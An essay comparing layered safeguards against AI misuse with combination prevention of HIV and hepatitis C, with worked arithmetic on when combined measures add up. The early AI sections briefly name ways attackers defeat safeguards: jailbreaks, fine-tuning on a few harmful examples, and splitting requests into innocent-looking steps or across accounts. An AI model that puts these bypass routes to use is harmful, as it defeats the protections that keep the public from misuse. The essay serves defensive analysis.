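# Combining Partial Safeguards Against AI Misuse, Compared with Combination Prevention of HIV and Hepatitis C

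## What it means for safeguards to add up to more than their parts

Combination prevention is the public-health practice of using several measures at once against an infection when none of them is good enough alone. Health services use it against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and hepatitis C, a liver infection that spreads mainly through blood and shared injecting equipment. Companies that run AI models take a similar approach to misuse, called defence in depth, an older engineering term. They use several safeguards, each with known ways to bypass it, and rely on the combination to work better than any one of them alone.

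In both fields, the case for combining measures starts with the shortcomings of single ones. Three decades into the HIV epidemic, *Understanding the Potential Impact of a Combination HIV Prevention Intervention* (Alsallaq, Baeten and colleagues, 2013) stated that no one intervention was effective, acceptable, feasible and affordable enough to control HIV across the general population of sub-Saharan Africa. Antiretroviral therapy (ART), which suppresses HIV in infected people and makes them far less infectious, does not reach people who never get tested. Syringe programmes supply sterile injecting equipment, and substitution therapy replaces injected opioids with prescribed methadone or buprenorphine, but some clients of both still share needles. In AI, the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimates that skilled attackers get past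 a model's safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

Each of these is a partial safeguard, meaning that it lowers a risk but, used alone, leaves a large part of it. Two usually lower the risk more than one. It is harder to tell whether two together prevent more than the sum of what each would prevent alone, and neither field has much evidence on this. *Investigating combination HIV prevention* (2015) objected that adding more measures does not show whether they work synergistically, and found a major gap between the evidence planners need and the evidence they have. For AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

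### The usual safeguards against misuse

Developers can intervene at several points between a model's training and harm from its misuse. They can filter the training data to keep the model from learning, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for harmful content and can block or flag them. A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. Developers also monitor accounts over time for patterns that no single request reveals. They check who their customers are and ban those who break the rules. They set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period. The safeguards that work together around one model or service are its stack.

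*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers five practices on three levels: data filtering and post-training for the model, monitoring and access control for deployment, and pre-release evaluations for governance. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards by what they do and describes where they fail. Data filtering is limited because much of the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, and because a user can paste the missing knowledge back into a prompt. Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place, so a jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) or further training on a few dozen harmful examples can bring it out again. Classifiers have trouble detecting a harmful request that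 an attacker splits into innocent-looking steps or spreads over several accounts.

Opinion on some of these safeguards is changing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards into a model, though the experiments are expensive and error-prone and give slow feedback. Still, Clifford wrote in *Preventing AI Misuse*, in the GPT-4 era, that "None are wholly reliable," and that judgment still holds.

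The standard approach is to layer safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls for several imperfect guardrails with "uncorrelated failure modes", meaning that they fail independently of each other. It makes no claim about which combination is best. Independence is a reasonable goal, but it helps less than people tend to assume, as some arithmetic shows.

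### Two baselines

Dodd, White and Garnett (2010), in *Notions of synergy for combinations of interventions against infectious diseases*, remarked that nobody had yet precisely defined "synergy" for public-health measures used together, and epidemiologists had been arguing about synergy between causes of disease since the 1970s. Much of the confusion about the term goes away once a writer states the baseline, the result that would count as no interaction.

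Let $R_0$ be the risk of harm with no measure in place, $R_A$ and $R_B$ the risks with measure A or measure B alone, and $R_{AB}$ the risk with both. ($R_0$ is a plain risk here, not the reproduction number, for which epidemiologists use the same symbol.) Measure A alone averts $R_0 - R_A$ and measure B alone averts $R_0 - R_B$. The additive baseline is the sum of those two amounts. Both measures together avert $R_0 - R_{AB}$, and subtracting the baseline from that leaves

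$$(R_0 - R_{AB}) - (R_0 - R_A) - (R_0 - R_B) = R_A + R_B - R_0 - R_{AB}.$$

If the result is above zero, the combination is super-additive: it averts more than its parts would separately. Below zero, it is sub-additive.

Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction*, derive the same expression for protective treatments and apply it to data from seven trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither drug, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. The separate reductions add up to 1.0 percentage point, but the two drugs together reduced the risk by 1.4 points, so the interaction would spare four more people in every thousand. However, the confidence interval ran from a negative interaction to a positive one several times the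 estimate, so even 27,020 participants were too few to show that the effect was real. Detecting super-additivity directly, in patients or in attacks on a chatbot, is therefore likely to require a great deal of data.

The independence baseline starts from a different picture, in which each measure cuts whatever risk remains by its own fraction. The fractions left then multiply:

$$R_0 \times \frac{R_A}{R_0} \times \frac{R_B}{R_0} = \frac{R_A R_B}{R_0}.$$

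For filters, the fraction left is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a filter lets through. The joint miss rate is the share that all the filters let through, and if they fail independently, it is the product of their separate miss rates.

Suppose two independent filters each block 50% of harmful requests. (Numbers for filters and routes are invented for easy arithmetic unless a source is named.) The second filter receives only the half that the first let through and blocks half of that, so together they block 75%, compared with an additive baseline of 100%. Two filters that block 10% each block 19% together, against a baseline of 20%. The gap is always the product of the two blocked shares, 25 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second, so weak independent measures nearly add up, while strong ones fall well short. White and Garnett illustrate this in *Multiple interventions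 to control the spread of HIV* with HIV's reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. If one measure cuts it by 20% and another by 30%, together they cut it by 44%, not 50%.

Safeguards that fail independently are therefore not synergistic. A developer who achieved the uncorrelated failures that the Frontier Model Forum asks for would have a sub-additive stack, in which each later layer adds less protection than it would provide alone. Such a stack could still be excellent, since five independent filters that each miss half of all attacks would together miss only about 3%.

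Better-chosen filters could outperform independent ones, up to a limit. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) considers two measures that each remove a share $\varepsilon$ of the risky contacts in a population. If a share $\phi$ is removed by both, the pair removes $2\varepsilon - \phi$. When $\varepsilon$ is 30%, the pair removes 30% with complete overlap, 51% under independence, and 60% with no overlap. The paper uses "synergy" for any result better than independence, so a pair that removed 55% would qualify. White and Abubakar (2016), in *Improving Control of Tuberculosis in Low-Burden Countries*, reserve the term for combinations that exceed the sum of the single effects. By their usage, 55% is redundancy, and no choice of $\phi$ could produce synergy, because 60% is both the sum and the maximum.

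The same limit applies to filters on a stream of requests. If each filter blocks the same requests in combination as it does alone, two filters together cannot block more requests than the sum of what each blocks alone. Diversity among filters is useful, but on this measure it can only raise a stack to the additive baseline, so super-additivity must have another source.

### Barriers in a row, and blocks on alternative routes

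One reason safeguards can add up to more than their parts is the layout of the paths to harm. An attacker facing several filters on a single path must get past all of them. Any one filter can stop the attack, so the first one installed already provides much of the protection. But if the attacker can reach the goal by either of two paths, blocking one looks nearly useless until the other is blocked too.

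Suppose an attacker tries two routes, each with an independent 0.8 probability of success. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability of harm is 0.96. Closing one route lowers that probability to 0.8, a reduction of 0.16. Closing both lowers it to zero, a reduction of 0.96, which is three times the sum of the single effects. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.96 − 0 = 0.64, well above zero. Closing both routes also beats the independence baseline, which would leave a risk of about 0.67.

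Safeguards can add up to more than their parts even if each blocks its route only partially, which matters when every available safeguard is partial. If each of two safeguards halves the success rate on its own route, from 0.8 to 0.4, then one alone lowers the overall chance of successful misuse by 0.08, and both together lower it by 0.32, twice the sum of their separate effects.

Epidemiologists also describe the contrast in terms of causes. In *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) consider a hypothetical group exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, in which 35 people in 1,000 develop lung cancer over ten years. With smoking alone, 10 would develop it, with asbestos alone 5, and with neither 1. Of the 35 cases, 21 occur only because the two exposures act jointly. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%,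 and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the paper misprints this as 61%). These shares add up to well over 100% because either step prevents the same 21 joint cases. The formula for preventive measures gives 5 + 10 − 35 − 1 = −21, which is negative because synergy between the causes creates redundancy between the measures against them. Similarly, denying either ingredient defeats an attack that needs both. By contrast, a person whom either exposure alone would make ill benefits only if both are removed.

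Real populations mix the two kinds, and population totals can hide both. Pearce and Greenland imagine a cohort of two people, one who falls ill from either exposure and one who falls ill only from both together. Removing either exposure alone prevents one illness, and removing both prevents two. The totals are additive even though neither person responds additively. Likewise, an additive result for a whole population of attackers would be a poor guide to what happens in any one attack.

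A super-additive pair of safeguards can also be close to useless. If the example had a third route that neither safeguard blocks, also with a success rate of 0.8, the probability of harm without safeguards would be 0.992. Closing one route would reduce that by 0.032 and closing two would reduce it by 0.192, again three times the sum of the separate reductions, but the attacker would still succeed four times in five. People who know which routes are blocked will start with the open one. The comparison between infection and misuse is weakest here, because a virus cannot plan like that.

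### Which harm to count

Whether safeguards add up to more than their parts also depends on which outcome is counted. Two independent filters that each stop half of what reaches them are sub-additive when the outcome is the number of requests stopped. But consider an attacker who needs three usable answers to finish a project, has 20 tries, and would succeed on half of them without filters. The attacker is then almost certain to finish. One filter lowers the chance to 91%, and both lower it to 46%. One filter therefore averts 9 percentage points of completed projects, while the pair averts 54. The first filter averts so few because it mostly removes successes the attacker didn't need.

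Infections behave similarly, because the size of an epidemic does not shrink in proportion to transmission. *Threshold Dynamics and Integrated Control of Cholera Transmission with Sanitation and Vaccination* (2025) models three controls at low intensity and finds an interaction of only 0.019 on the scale of the reproduction number. But the same combination reduces cumulative infections over 100 days by 0.315 more than the independence baseline, or nearly a third of all infections. White and Garnett conclude more generally that the combined effect of HIV measures on prevalence, the share of a population infected at one time, is almost always larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

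### What to look for

Four mechanisms can lift a combination above the additive baseline.

- Thresholds: an epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and two measures may cross that line where neither would alone.
- Alternative routes: a block on one path pays off only when another block covers the path beside it.
- One measure enabling another: an HIV test finds the people who can start ART, and a filter that keeps blocking the same user shows a developer whom to ban.
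- Several successes required: an attacker who needs many good answers in a limited number of tries can absorb the losses from one filter more easily than from two.

Four others hold a combination down.

- Shared misses: the attack that gets past one layer also gets past the next, the problem of correlated failure that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises against defence in depth.
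- Overlapping targets: two measures protect against the same risk in the same people, as Alsallaq and colleagues found for patients who had both started ART and cut back on risky sex.
- Ceilings: where one measure already averts nearly everything, the next has little left to avert, and in the cholera model the excess over independence closes again at high intensity.
- Substitute routes: attackers move to something outside the stack, such as a rival model without safeguards or an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify beyond the developer's control.

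Dodd and colleagues used a general model of infection in a population with unequal risks. They found that synergy was easiest to achieve between measures that work poorly alone, and that it was greater when the measures reached fewer of the same people. They also found that measures that are redundant when everyone receives them can regain substantial synergy when health services target them. Synergy therefore depends on who receives each measure as well as on which measures are combined.

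Several of these mechanisms can operate at once and have opposite effects. *Optimal One Health control of antimicrobial resistance* (2026) models the spread of drug-resistant bacteria among people, animals and soil, with parameters from Burkina Faso. The best combination of three interventions averts 17.3% of the time that people spend carrying resistant bacteria, while the best single strategies avert a total of 16.1%. This 1.2-point difference overstates the benefit of combining them, because the single strategies use different levels of effort from the combination. With each component held at its level in the combination, the sum rises to 16.9% and the difference shrinks to 0.4 points. Even this depends on transmission inside households. When the modellers switched household transmission off, only the feedback from the wider community remained, which gives diminishing returns, and the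 combination averted less than the sum of its parts, 23.3% against 23.8%. In 60 other sets of parameters, the combination averted more than the sum of the three single strategies 75% of the time.

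## Hepatitis C: substitution therapy, clean syringes and antiviral drugs

In high-income countries, most people who catch hepatitis C get it by injecting drugs with equipment that someone else has used. Needles carry the greatest risk, but the spoons and filters used to prepare a dose can also spread the virus. About a quarter of infected people clear the virus without treatment. In the rest, the infection becomes chronic and after many years may lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. There is no vaccine, and people who clear the virus, with or without treatment, can catch it again.

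The three main measures act at different points in this process. Substitution therapy reduces how often people inject, and syringe programmes make each remaining injection less likely to involve a used needle. *Rapid Decline in HCV Incidence among People Who Inject Drugs* (Palmateer, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in Scottish surveys from 2008 to 2012, people on substitution therapy had nearly 80% lower odds of injecting daily, while people with plenty of sterile syringes had about 55% lower odds of sharing them. Antiviral treatment cures people who could pass the virus on. The older drugs, pegylated interferon and ribavirin, took about 24 weeks and cured about 61% of patients who were still injecting. Direct-acting antivirals, which replaced them from the mid-2010s, cure more than 90%, usually within 12 weeks.

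These measures look like good candidates for synergy. White and Abubakar expected combinations to exceed the sum of their parts most often when the measures target different steps in transmission and each is only moderately effective alone. Substitution therapy and clean syringes meet both conditions, as did the older antiviral drugs.

### Two ways of not catching the virus

*Combination Interventions to Prevent HCV Transmission Among People Who Inject Drugs* (Martin, Hickman and colleagues, 2013) provides the most useful estimates for a first test, taken from pooled British data. People on substitution therapy alone have 0.48 times the risk of catching hepatitis C compared with people who receive neither substitution therapy nor high-coverage syringes, meaning at least one sterile syringe per injection. The figure is 0.50 for high-coverage syringes alone and 0.21 for both measures together.

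Separately, the two measures avert 52% and 50% of the risk. These add up to 102%, so the combined effect has to be sub-additive. Together the measures avert 79%. The independence baseline for the remaining risk is 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24. The estimate of 0.21 is slightly better, by 3 infections out of every 100 that would occur with neither measure.

The data are far too imprecise to support such a small difference. The interval around 0.21 runs from 0.08 to 0.52. At the lower end the two measures would reinforce each other strongly, and at the upper end the second would add nothing to the first. The intervals for the single measures are wider still (0.17 to 1.33 for substitution therapy, 0.22 to 1.12 for syringes), and both include no effect. The data are good evidence that people who receive both measures are safer, but they provide almost no information about how the measures interact.

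The Scottish surveys had nearly 8,000 participants and ran into the same problem. Palmateer and colleagues looked for people who carried the virus but had not yet developed antibodies, a sign of infection within the previous month or two, and found 53. They estimated the odds of recent infection twice, once counting each person equally and once giving more weight to people who injected more often. (They also set the bar for high coverage at two syringes per injection. Because recent infection was rare, their odds ratios can stand in for relative risks.)

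| Data | Substitution therapy only | High-coverage syringes only | Both | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled British data | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Scottish surveys, each person counted equally | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Scottish surveys, weighted by injections | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

In the unweighted analysis, people with both measures did no better than people with syringes alone, and clearly worse than expected if the two effects were independent. In the weighted analysis, they did about twice as well as expected under independence. Both analyses use the same people and infections, so the same data could support a claim of either redundancy or synergy, depending on the weighting. The only consistent result is that the two measures together fall short of the additive baseline.

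Reviews of the wider literature also leave the effect of each measure alone uncertain. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues, which covered studies up to 2015, put the relative risk for high-coverage syringes alone at 0.79, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.61. Puzhko, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022) cite that figure in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users*. They graded the evidence of protection against hepatitis C as sufficient for the two measures together but only tentative for substitution therapy alone. A larger effect is easier to detect, so the higher grade for the combination does not establish synergy. Later the same year, Palmateer, Hamill and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions to prevent HIV and Hepatitis C among people who inject drugs*, judged the evidence sufficient for substitution therapy alone too.

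### The Amsterdam cohort

One study at first seems to show strong super-additivity. Van Den Berg, Smit and colleagues (2007), in *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, followed drug users in Amsterdam, where the city had offered methadone and needle exchange since the early days of the HIV epidemic. Of 168 participants who had injected drugs and did not have hepatitis C when their follow-up began, 58 caught it. Those who participated fully had an adjusted infection rate 0.36 times that of people who injected and used neither service (interval 0.13 to 1.03). For those who participated partially, the ratio was 1.17 (0.59 to 2.31). If partial participation does nothing and full participation prevents nearly two-thirds of infections, the services achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

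The problem is the definition of full participation, which required at least 60 milligrams of methadone a day and either getting every needle from the exchange or not injecting at all. Everyone in the partial group was still injecting. Across the cohort, people who had injected in the previous six months caught hepatitis C at a rate of 20.7 per 100 person-years, against 1.6 for people who had not. A participant who stopped injecting because of methadone therefore counted as a success for the combination, even though that person no longer used syringes.

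The partial group also doesn't show what either measure does alone, because it mixed people on methadone who got some or none of their needles from the exchange with people on a low dose, or none, who got all their needles there. The full group had only six infections. The cohort is decent evidence that people who make full use of both services are at lower risk, but weak evidence that the services work only in combination.

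Later work improved the estimate but did not fill this gap. *The effect of needle and syringe program and opioid agonist therapy* reanalysed the Amsterdam data as an emulated trial, which arranges observational records to imitate a randomised experiment. *Comprehensive needle and syringe program and opioid agonist therapy* (2023) pooled emulated trials from Amsterdam, Vancouver and Melbourne and found that full participation cut the risk of hepatitis C by 76% (hazard ratio 0.24, interval 0.11 to 0.51), with little variation between cities. Both analyses compared full participation with a group that combined partial participation and none. This is a sensible way to test whether comprehensive services work, but it can't test for synergy, which requires separating partial participation from none.

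The fall in infections across the whole city is even harder to interpret. The rate of new infections in the cohort dropped from 27.5 per 100 person-years in the late 1980s to about 2 in the 2000s. *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* lists several likely contributors besides the services, including changes in drug markets and the deaths of people who took the greatest risks.

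### Adding a cure

Substitution therapy and clean syringes prevent new infections but do not cure existing ones. Martin and colleagues modeled a population of people who inject drugs to find out how much antiviral treatment would add. People in the model move on and off substitution therapy and high-coverage syringe programs, staying about eight months on each. They catch the virus at a rate that depends on how many others have it, and a set number of the chronically infected start treatment each year. People who are cured can catch the virus again, and people whose treatment fails are not treated again. About 8.5% of people leave the population each year because they stop injecting or die.

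Starting from no coverage, the two preventive measures alone could not cut chronic prevalence by more than 45% within ten years. Larger reductions always required treatment. With a starting prevalence of 40%, halving it took 38 courses of the older drugs a year for every 1,000 people. If services also raised substitution therapy and high-coverage syringes to 40% of the population each, 23 courses were enough. The same increase in coverage reduced the courses needed from 18 to 10 at a starting prevalence of 20%, and from 68 to 42 at 60%. With direct-acting antivirals instead of the older drugs, the 23 courses needed at 40% prevalence fell to 16.

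Adding the two preventive measures clearly helps reach the target, cutting the treatment courses needed from 38 to 23, but this saving doesn't establish synergy because additive measures would also produce one. Suppose each course does the same amount of good, so that 38 courses deliver the full 50% reduction in prevalence and 23 deliver about 30%. The preventive measures then have to supply the remaining 20%. If they would reduce prevalence by exactly 20% without treatment, the saving is what addition predicts. If they would achieve 30% alone, 15 courses should have been enough, and needing 23 would be a sign of sub-additivity. Testing for super-additivity therefore requires comparing the saving with the effect of the preventive measures alone.

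Courses of antiviral treatment do not all reduce prevalence by the same amount. *Hepatitis C virus treatment for prevention among people who inject drugs* (Martin, Vickerman and colleagues, 2013) modelled direct-acting antivirals in three cities over 15 years. In Vancouver, where 65% of people who injected had chronic infection, treating 20 people per 1,000 each year reduced prevalence by 9%. Treating 80 reduced it by 54%, to 30%. Four times the treatment had six times the effect, partly because a fixed number of courses reaches a growing share of infected people as their number falls. Measured against the additive baseline, treatment is super-additive with itself. Some of the apparent synergy between two measures may therefore come from doing more in total, and a planner might get the same gain by expanding only one of them.

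There is a good case for combining the measures even without synergy. In 2013, a full course of the older antiviral drugs cost $16,000 to $33,000, while a year of high-coverage syringe provision cost about $500 per person and a year of substitution therapy about $3,650 to $5,475. Syringe provision and substitution therapy also reduce HIV transmission, and substitution therapy reduces overdose deaths.

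A direct test needs results for each measure alone and for both together. Khan, Duncan and colleagues (2018) report such results in *Combination interventions for Hepatitis C and Cirrhosis reduction*. They simulated 10,000 people who inject drugs, based on survey data from New York City. They treated substitution therapy and intensive syringe access as one package, which cut a participant's risky contacts by 80% for a year, and compared it with direct-acting antivirals over 15 years. With no new measures, 11.0 people per 100 caught the virus each year.

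At the lowest intensity, 5% of infected people received treatment each year and 20% of the population joined the package. Treatment alone lowered the annual rate of new infections by 0.60 and the package alone by 1.57, which add up to 2.17. Together they lowered it by 2.28, a difference within the simulation's random variation. At the highest intensity, with 20% treated and 80% in the package, the separate reductions were 3.11 and 6.62, which add up to 9.73, but the combined reduction was only 8.07. Khan and colleagues concluded that "the total gain is the sum of the impacts of each in isolation". Their figures support this at low intensity, where the effects of independent measures nearly add up anyway. At high intensity, the combined reduction was clearly smaller than the sum and close to the independence baseline, which predicts a remaining rate of 3.14, compared with 2.93 in the simulation.

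The simulation probably showed no more dramatic effect because people constantly left the population and half of their replacements arrived already infected. The virus kept coming back from outside, so transmission could never die out, however well the measures worked. This ruled out the most powerful way for combined measures against an infectious disease to achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

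### How a threshold produces super-additivity

The simplest model of an infection without lasting immunity shows how that route works. Everyone is either infected or susceptible, and people mix at random. Write $R$ for the reproduction number and $p$ for the prevalence. When a share $p$ already has the virus, only the remaining $1-p$ can catch it, so each infected person infects $R(1-p)$ others on average instead of $R$. Prevalence stops changing when each infection exactly replaces itself:

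$$R(1-p) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

If $R$ is 1 or less, infections fail to replace themselves and long-run prevalence is zero.

Two measures that each cut $R$ by 30%, independently of each other, together leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of it. This 51% cut is smaller than the 60% sum of the separate cuts, so the pair is sub-additive on the scale of $R$. Its effect on prevalence depends on the epidemic's starting point.

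| $R$ before any measure | Prevalence with neither | With one | With both | Sum of the separate reductions | Reduction together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 64.3% | 49.0% | 21.4 points | 26.0 points |
| 2 | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 42.9 points | 50.0 points |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 33.3 points | 16.7 points |

When $R$ is 4, the combination is super-additive even though the infection persists. At 75% prevalence, three out of four contacts that could transmit the virus are with people who already have it. The first measure mostly removes contacts that would have infected nobody new, and the second removes more that matter. This holds for any pair of independent measures as long as the infection survives both. If they leave fractions $a$ and $b$ of $R$, the reduction in prevalence exceeds the sum of the separate reductions by

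$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)\left(\frac{1}{b}-1\right),$$

which is always positive. With $a = b = 0.7$ and $R = 4$, it comes to 4.6 percentage points.

When $R$ is 2, one measure lowers it to 1.4, and the infection persists at a lower level. Using both lowers it to 0.98, just under the threshold, and transmission dies out. When $R$ is 1.2, either measure alone brings it below the threshold, and the second is redundant. A single measure can end transmission only if $R$ is below about 1.43, but the pair is sub-additive whenever $R$ is below about 1.86, meaning that their separate reductions in prevalence add up to more than the reduction from using both. Between those values, the pair is sub-additive even though both measures are needed to eliminate the infection.

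Malaria models show the same pattern. *Mass campaigns combining antimalarial drugs and anti-infective vaccines as seasonal interventions* looked for combinations of measures that stopped transmission in simulations more often than the sum of the measures' separate success rates. Such combinations were less common where malaria was already rare, because the drugs alone had a better chance of ending transmission there. *Medical and entomological malarial interventions* found synergy between mass drug treatment and mosquito control when they were used at the same time, since the drugs clear the parasite from people and mosquito control keeps it from returning. Similarly, antiviral drugs clear hepatitis C from people and clean syringes help keep it from returning.

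The three-city study assumed a chronic prevalence of 25% in Edinburgh, 50% in Melbourne and 65% in Vancouver. Taken literally, the formula would convert these to reproduction numbers of about 1.3, 2 and 2.9. The same pair of measures would then be redundant in Edinburgh, just end transmission in Melbourne, and be super-additive in Vancouver without ending transmission. These numbers are too crude for planning, because real populations mix unevenly and all three cities already had prevention services when researchers measured prevalence.

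The formula also describes the long run, which hepatitis C takes many years to reach. People with chronic infection remain in the infected injecting population until they are cured, die or stop injecting. In these models, people inject for 11 years on average. Preventive measures that would eventually push the virus below its threshold can therefore still leave many people infected a decade later. This is largely why Martin and colleagues found that big reductions within ten years required treatment. They also found that substitution therapy and clean syringes had more effect where people injected for shorter periods, since infected people then left the population sooner.

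### Treatment through substitution programmes

Substitution therapy can also make it easier to deliver antiviral drugs. People who inject drugs are often out of touch with hospitals, but those on substitution therapy see a health service regularly, which makes it a natural place to test for hepatitis C and treat it. Martin and colleagues modelled an extreme version of this arrangement, in which only people on substitution therapy could get antiviral drugs.

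In the model, if the programme treated every infected client each year, prevalence halved within ten years once substitution therapy and high-coverage syringe provision each reached 18% to 24% of people who inject, depending on initial prevalence. If it treated only 5% of its clients a year, the coverage needed rose to between 25% and 58%, which is still only about 12 to 29 treatment courses a year per 1,000 people who inject. Without treatment, no level of coverage halved prevalence in that time.

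Under this rule the combination is super-additive almost by definition. An antiviral drug that nobody can get without a substitution programme prevents nothing on its own, so its entire effect within the programme counts as a gain over the sum of the parts. How much of this gain carries over to the real world depends on whether the programme leads to treatment for people who would otherwise have gone untreated. In the three-city model, where the number of courses was fixed, restricting them to people on substitution therapy made little difference to the result.

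Scotland offers some evidence that it does. Its health service moved hepatitis C treatment out of hospitals and into drug treatment centres, pharmacies, needle exchanges and prisons. Palmateer, Samartsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Antiviral Therapy Scale‐Up Among People Who Inject Drugs in Scotland*, report that in Greater Glasgow and Clyde 72% of treated survey participants had started treatment in hospital in 2017–18. By 2022–23, 71% had started it in the community. Over the same period, the share of eligible people who had ever received treatment rose from 31% to 78%. Better drugs and more funding surely also contributed to this increase, but it seems unlikely that hospitals alone would have reached so many people.

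### Tayside, and what happens after a cure

The Scottish region of Tayside expanded treatment earliest and fastest. Its health service aimed to cure enough people to stop the virus from spreading, an approach called treatment as prevention. Researchers predicted that treating at least 500 more people who injected drugs would reduce chronic infection from about 30% to below 10%. Between 2015–16 and 2022–23, the share of survey participants with active infection fell from 29% to 4%. By 2022–23, 95% of those eligible had received treatment. After adjusting for changes in who took part, Palmateer and colleagues estimate a 53% probability that the prevalence of active infection among people with antibodies had fallen by 80% since 2015. They used this measure as a proxy for the World Health Organization's target for new infections.

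This is the best real-world evidence that antiviral drugs can do what the models predicted. Other parts of Scotland expanded treatment later and saw smaller falls, from 46% to 16% in Greater Glasgow and Clyde and from 32% to 15% in the rest of the country. The result is more impressive because cocaine injecting, which usually involves more frequent injections, rose from 15% to 63% among participants across Scotland who were injecting.

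Tayside provides incomplete evidence of synergy. Throughout the period, more than three-quarters of Scottish participants were on substitution therapy, and about two-thirds or more of those who injected had at least one sterile syringe per injection. The region therefore shows what antiviral treatment adds where both other measures are already widespread. Calculating the interaction would also require data from a place that expanded antiviral treatment without the other two measures, and from one that used none of the three. The survey also recruited people at services that hand out injecting equipment, so it may have missed people whom none of the measures reached. The final figure of 4% is based on seven infected people out of 186.

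Treatment would probably do less well alone, mainly because people can be reinfected. A cured person who shares needles again is as exposed as before. In 2018, midway through Tayside's programme, researchers saw reinfection rates rise as treatment expanded. Iceland cut active infection among people who inject drugs from 43% to 12% in two years, but has since had a high rate of reinfection alongside widespread stimulant use. Substitution therapy replaces opioids, so it offers little to people who inject mainly cocaine or amphetamines. In Stockholm, prevalence halved between 2013 and 2021, but the rate of new infections stayed high.

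*HCV elimination among people who inject drugs* (Gountas, Sypsa and colleagues, 2018) models how much preventive services help once treatment is available. The target was an 80% drop in new infections by 2030. The model assumed that 40% of people who inject drugs were in substitution or syringe programmes at the start, and that a cured person is as likely to catch the virus as anyone else. Raising programme coverage to 75% reduced the amount of treatment needed by only 3.5% to 6.5% where prevalence began at 30%, and by 11% to 15% where it began at 60%. These reductions are much smaller than those Martin and colleagues found, probably in part because coverage rose by only about 3 percentage points a year and did not reach 75% until 2030. People's behaviour after treatment had a larger effect. The need for treatment fell by 26% if they halved their risky injecting and rose by 17% if they increased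 it by half.

Expanding the preventive services saved less than a tenth of the drugs needed to reach elimination, but it made much of the difference to whether elimination lasted. Gountas and colleagues tested this by stopping all treatment in 2030, in what they call a worst case, and following the virus for another ten years. Where prevalence had begun at 30% or 45%, the expanded services kept infections from rebounding. With coverage left at 40%, the epidemic could start to grow again. Where prevalence had begun at 60%, preventing a rebound required both the expanded services and counselling that reduced the risk of reinfection by 30%.

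## HIV models that test each measure alone and together

Real places like Tayside provide only one or two of the results needed to test for interaction. A computer model can provide all of them, because modellers can rerun the same epidemic and change only the measures.

*Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness of Oral Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (Alistar, Owens and Brandeau, 2014) models methadone, ART and pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) in Ukraine, alone and together. PrEP is a daily pill that uninfected people take to avoid catching HIV.

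### Methadone, PrEP and ART in Ukraine

The model follows a million adults aged 15 to 49 for 20 years. It sorts them into 20 groups by whether they inject drugs, whether they have HIV and how advanced it is, and which measures they receive. Only 1.6% inject drugs, but 41.2% of them have HIV at the start, compared with 0.99% of everyone else. The virus spreads through shared injecting equipment and sex. People who inject drugs have more than half of their sexual contacts with people who don't, so the infection keeps passing into the general population.

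Methadone goes to 25% of people who inject and cuts their sharing of equipment by 85%. PrEP goes to either 25% or 50% of uninfected people who inject and lowers their risk from needles and from sex by 49%, the figure from a trial in Bangkok. ART goes to 80% of the infected people who qualify for it, up from about 22%. It makes them 96% less infectious through sex but only 50% less through shared equipment. The last figure is an assumption, because nobody had measured ART's effect on transmission through shared equipment.

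Over the 20 years, methadone alone averts 4,723 infections, ART alone averts 3,935, and PrEP alone averts 3,552 at the lower coverage and 5,464 at the higher. The table compares the combinations with the additive baseline. The last two columns show how much of the difference is among people who inject drugs and how much is among everyone else, and can be off by one because of rounding.

| Combination | Infections averted | Sum of separate effects | Difference | People who inject | Everyone else |
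|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone, PrEP 25% | 9,130 | 8,275 | +855 | +706 | +150 |
| Methadone, PrEP 50% | 11,072 | 10,187 | +885 | +766 | +119 |
| Methadone, ART | 8,164 | 8,658 | −494 | −67 | −428 |
| PrEP 25%, ART | 7,548 | 7,487 | +61 | +196 | −135 |
| PrEP 50%, ART | 9,401 | 9,399 | +2 | +469 | −468 |
| All three, PrEP 25% | 12,453 | 12,210 | +243 | +705 | −463 |
| All three, PrEP 50% | 14,267 | 14,122 | +145 | +740 | −596 |

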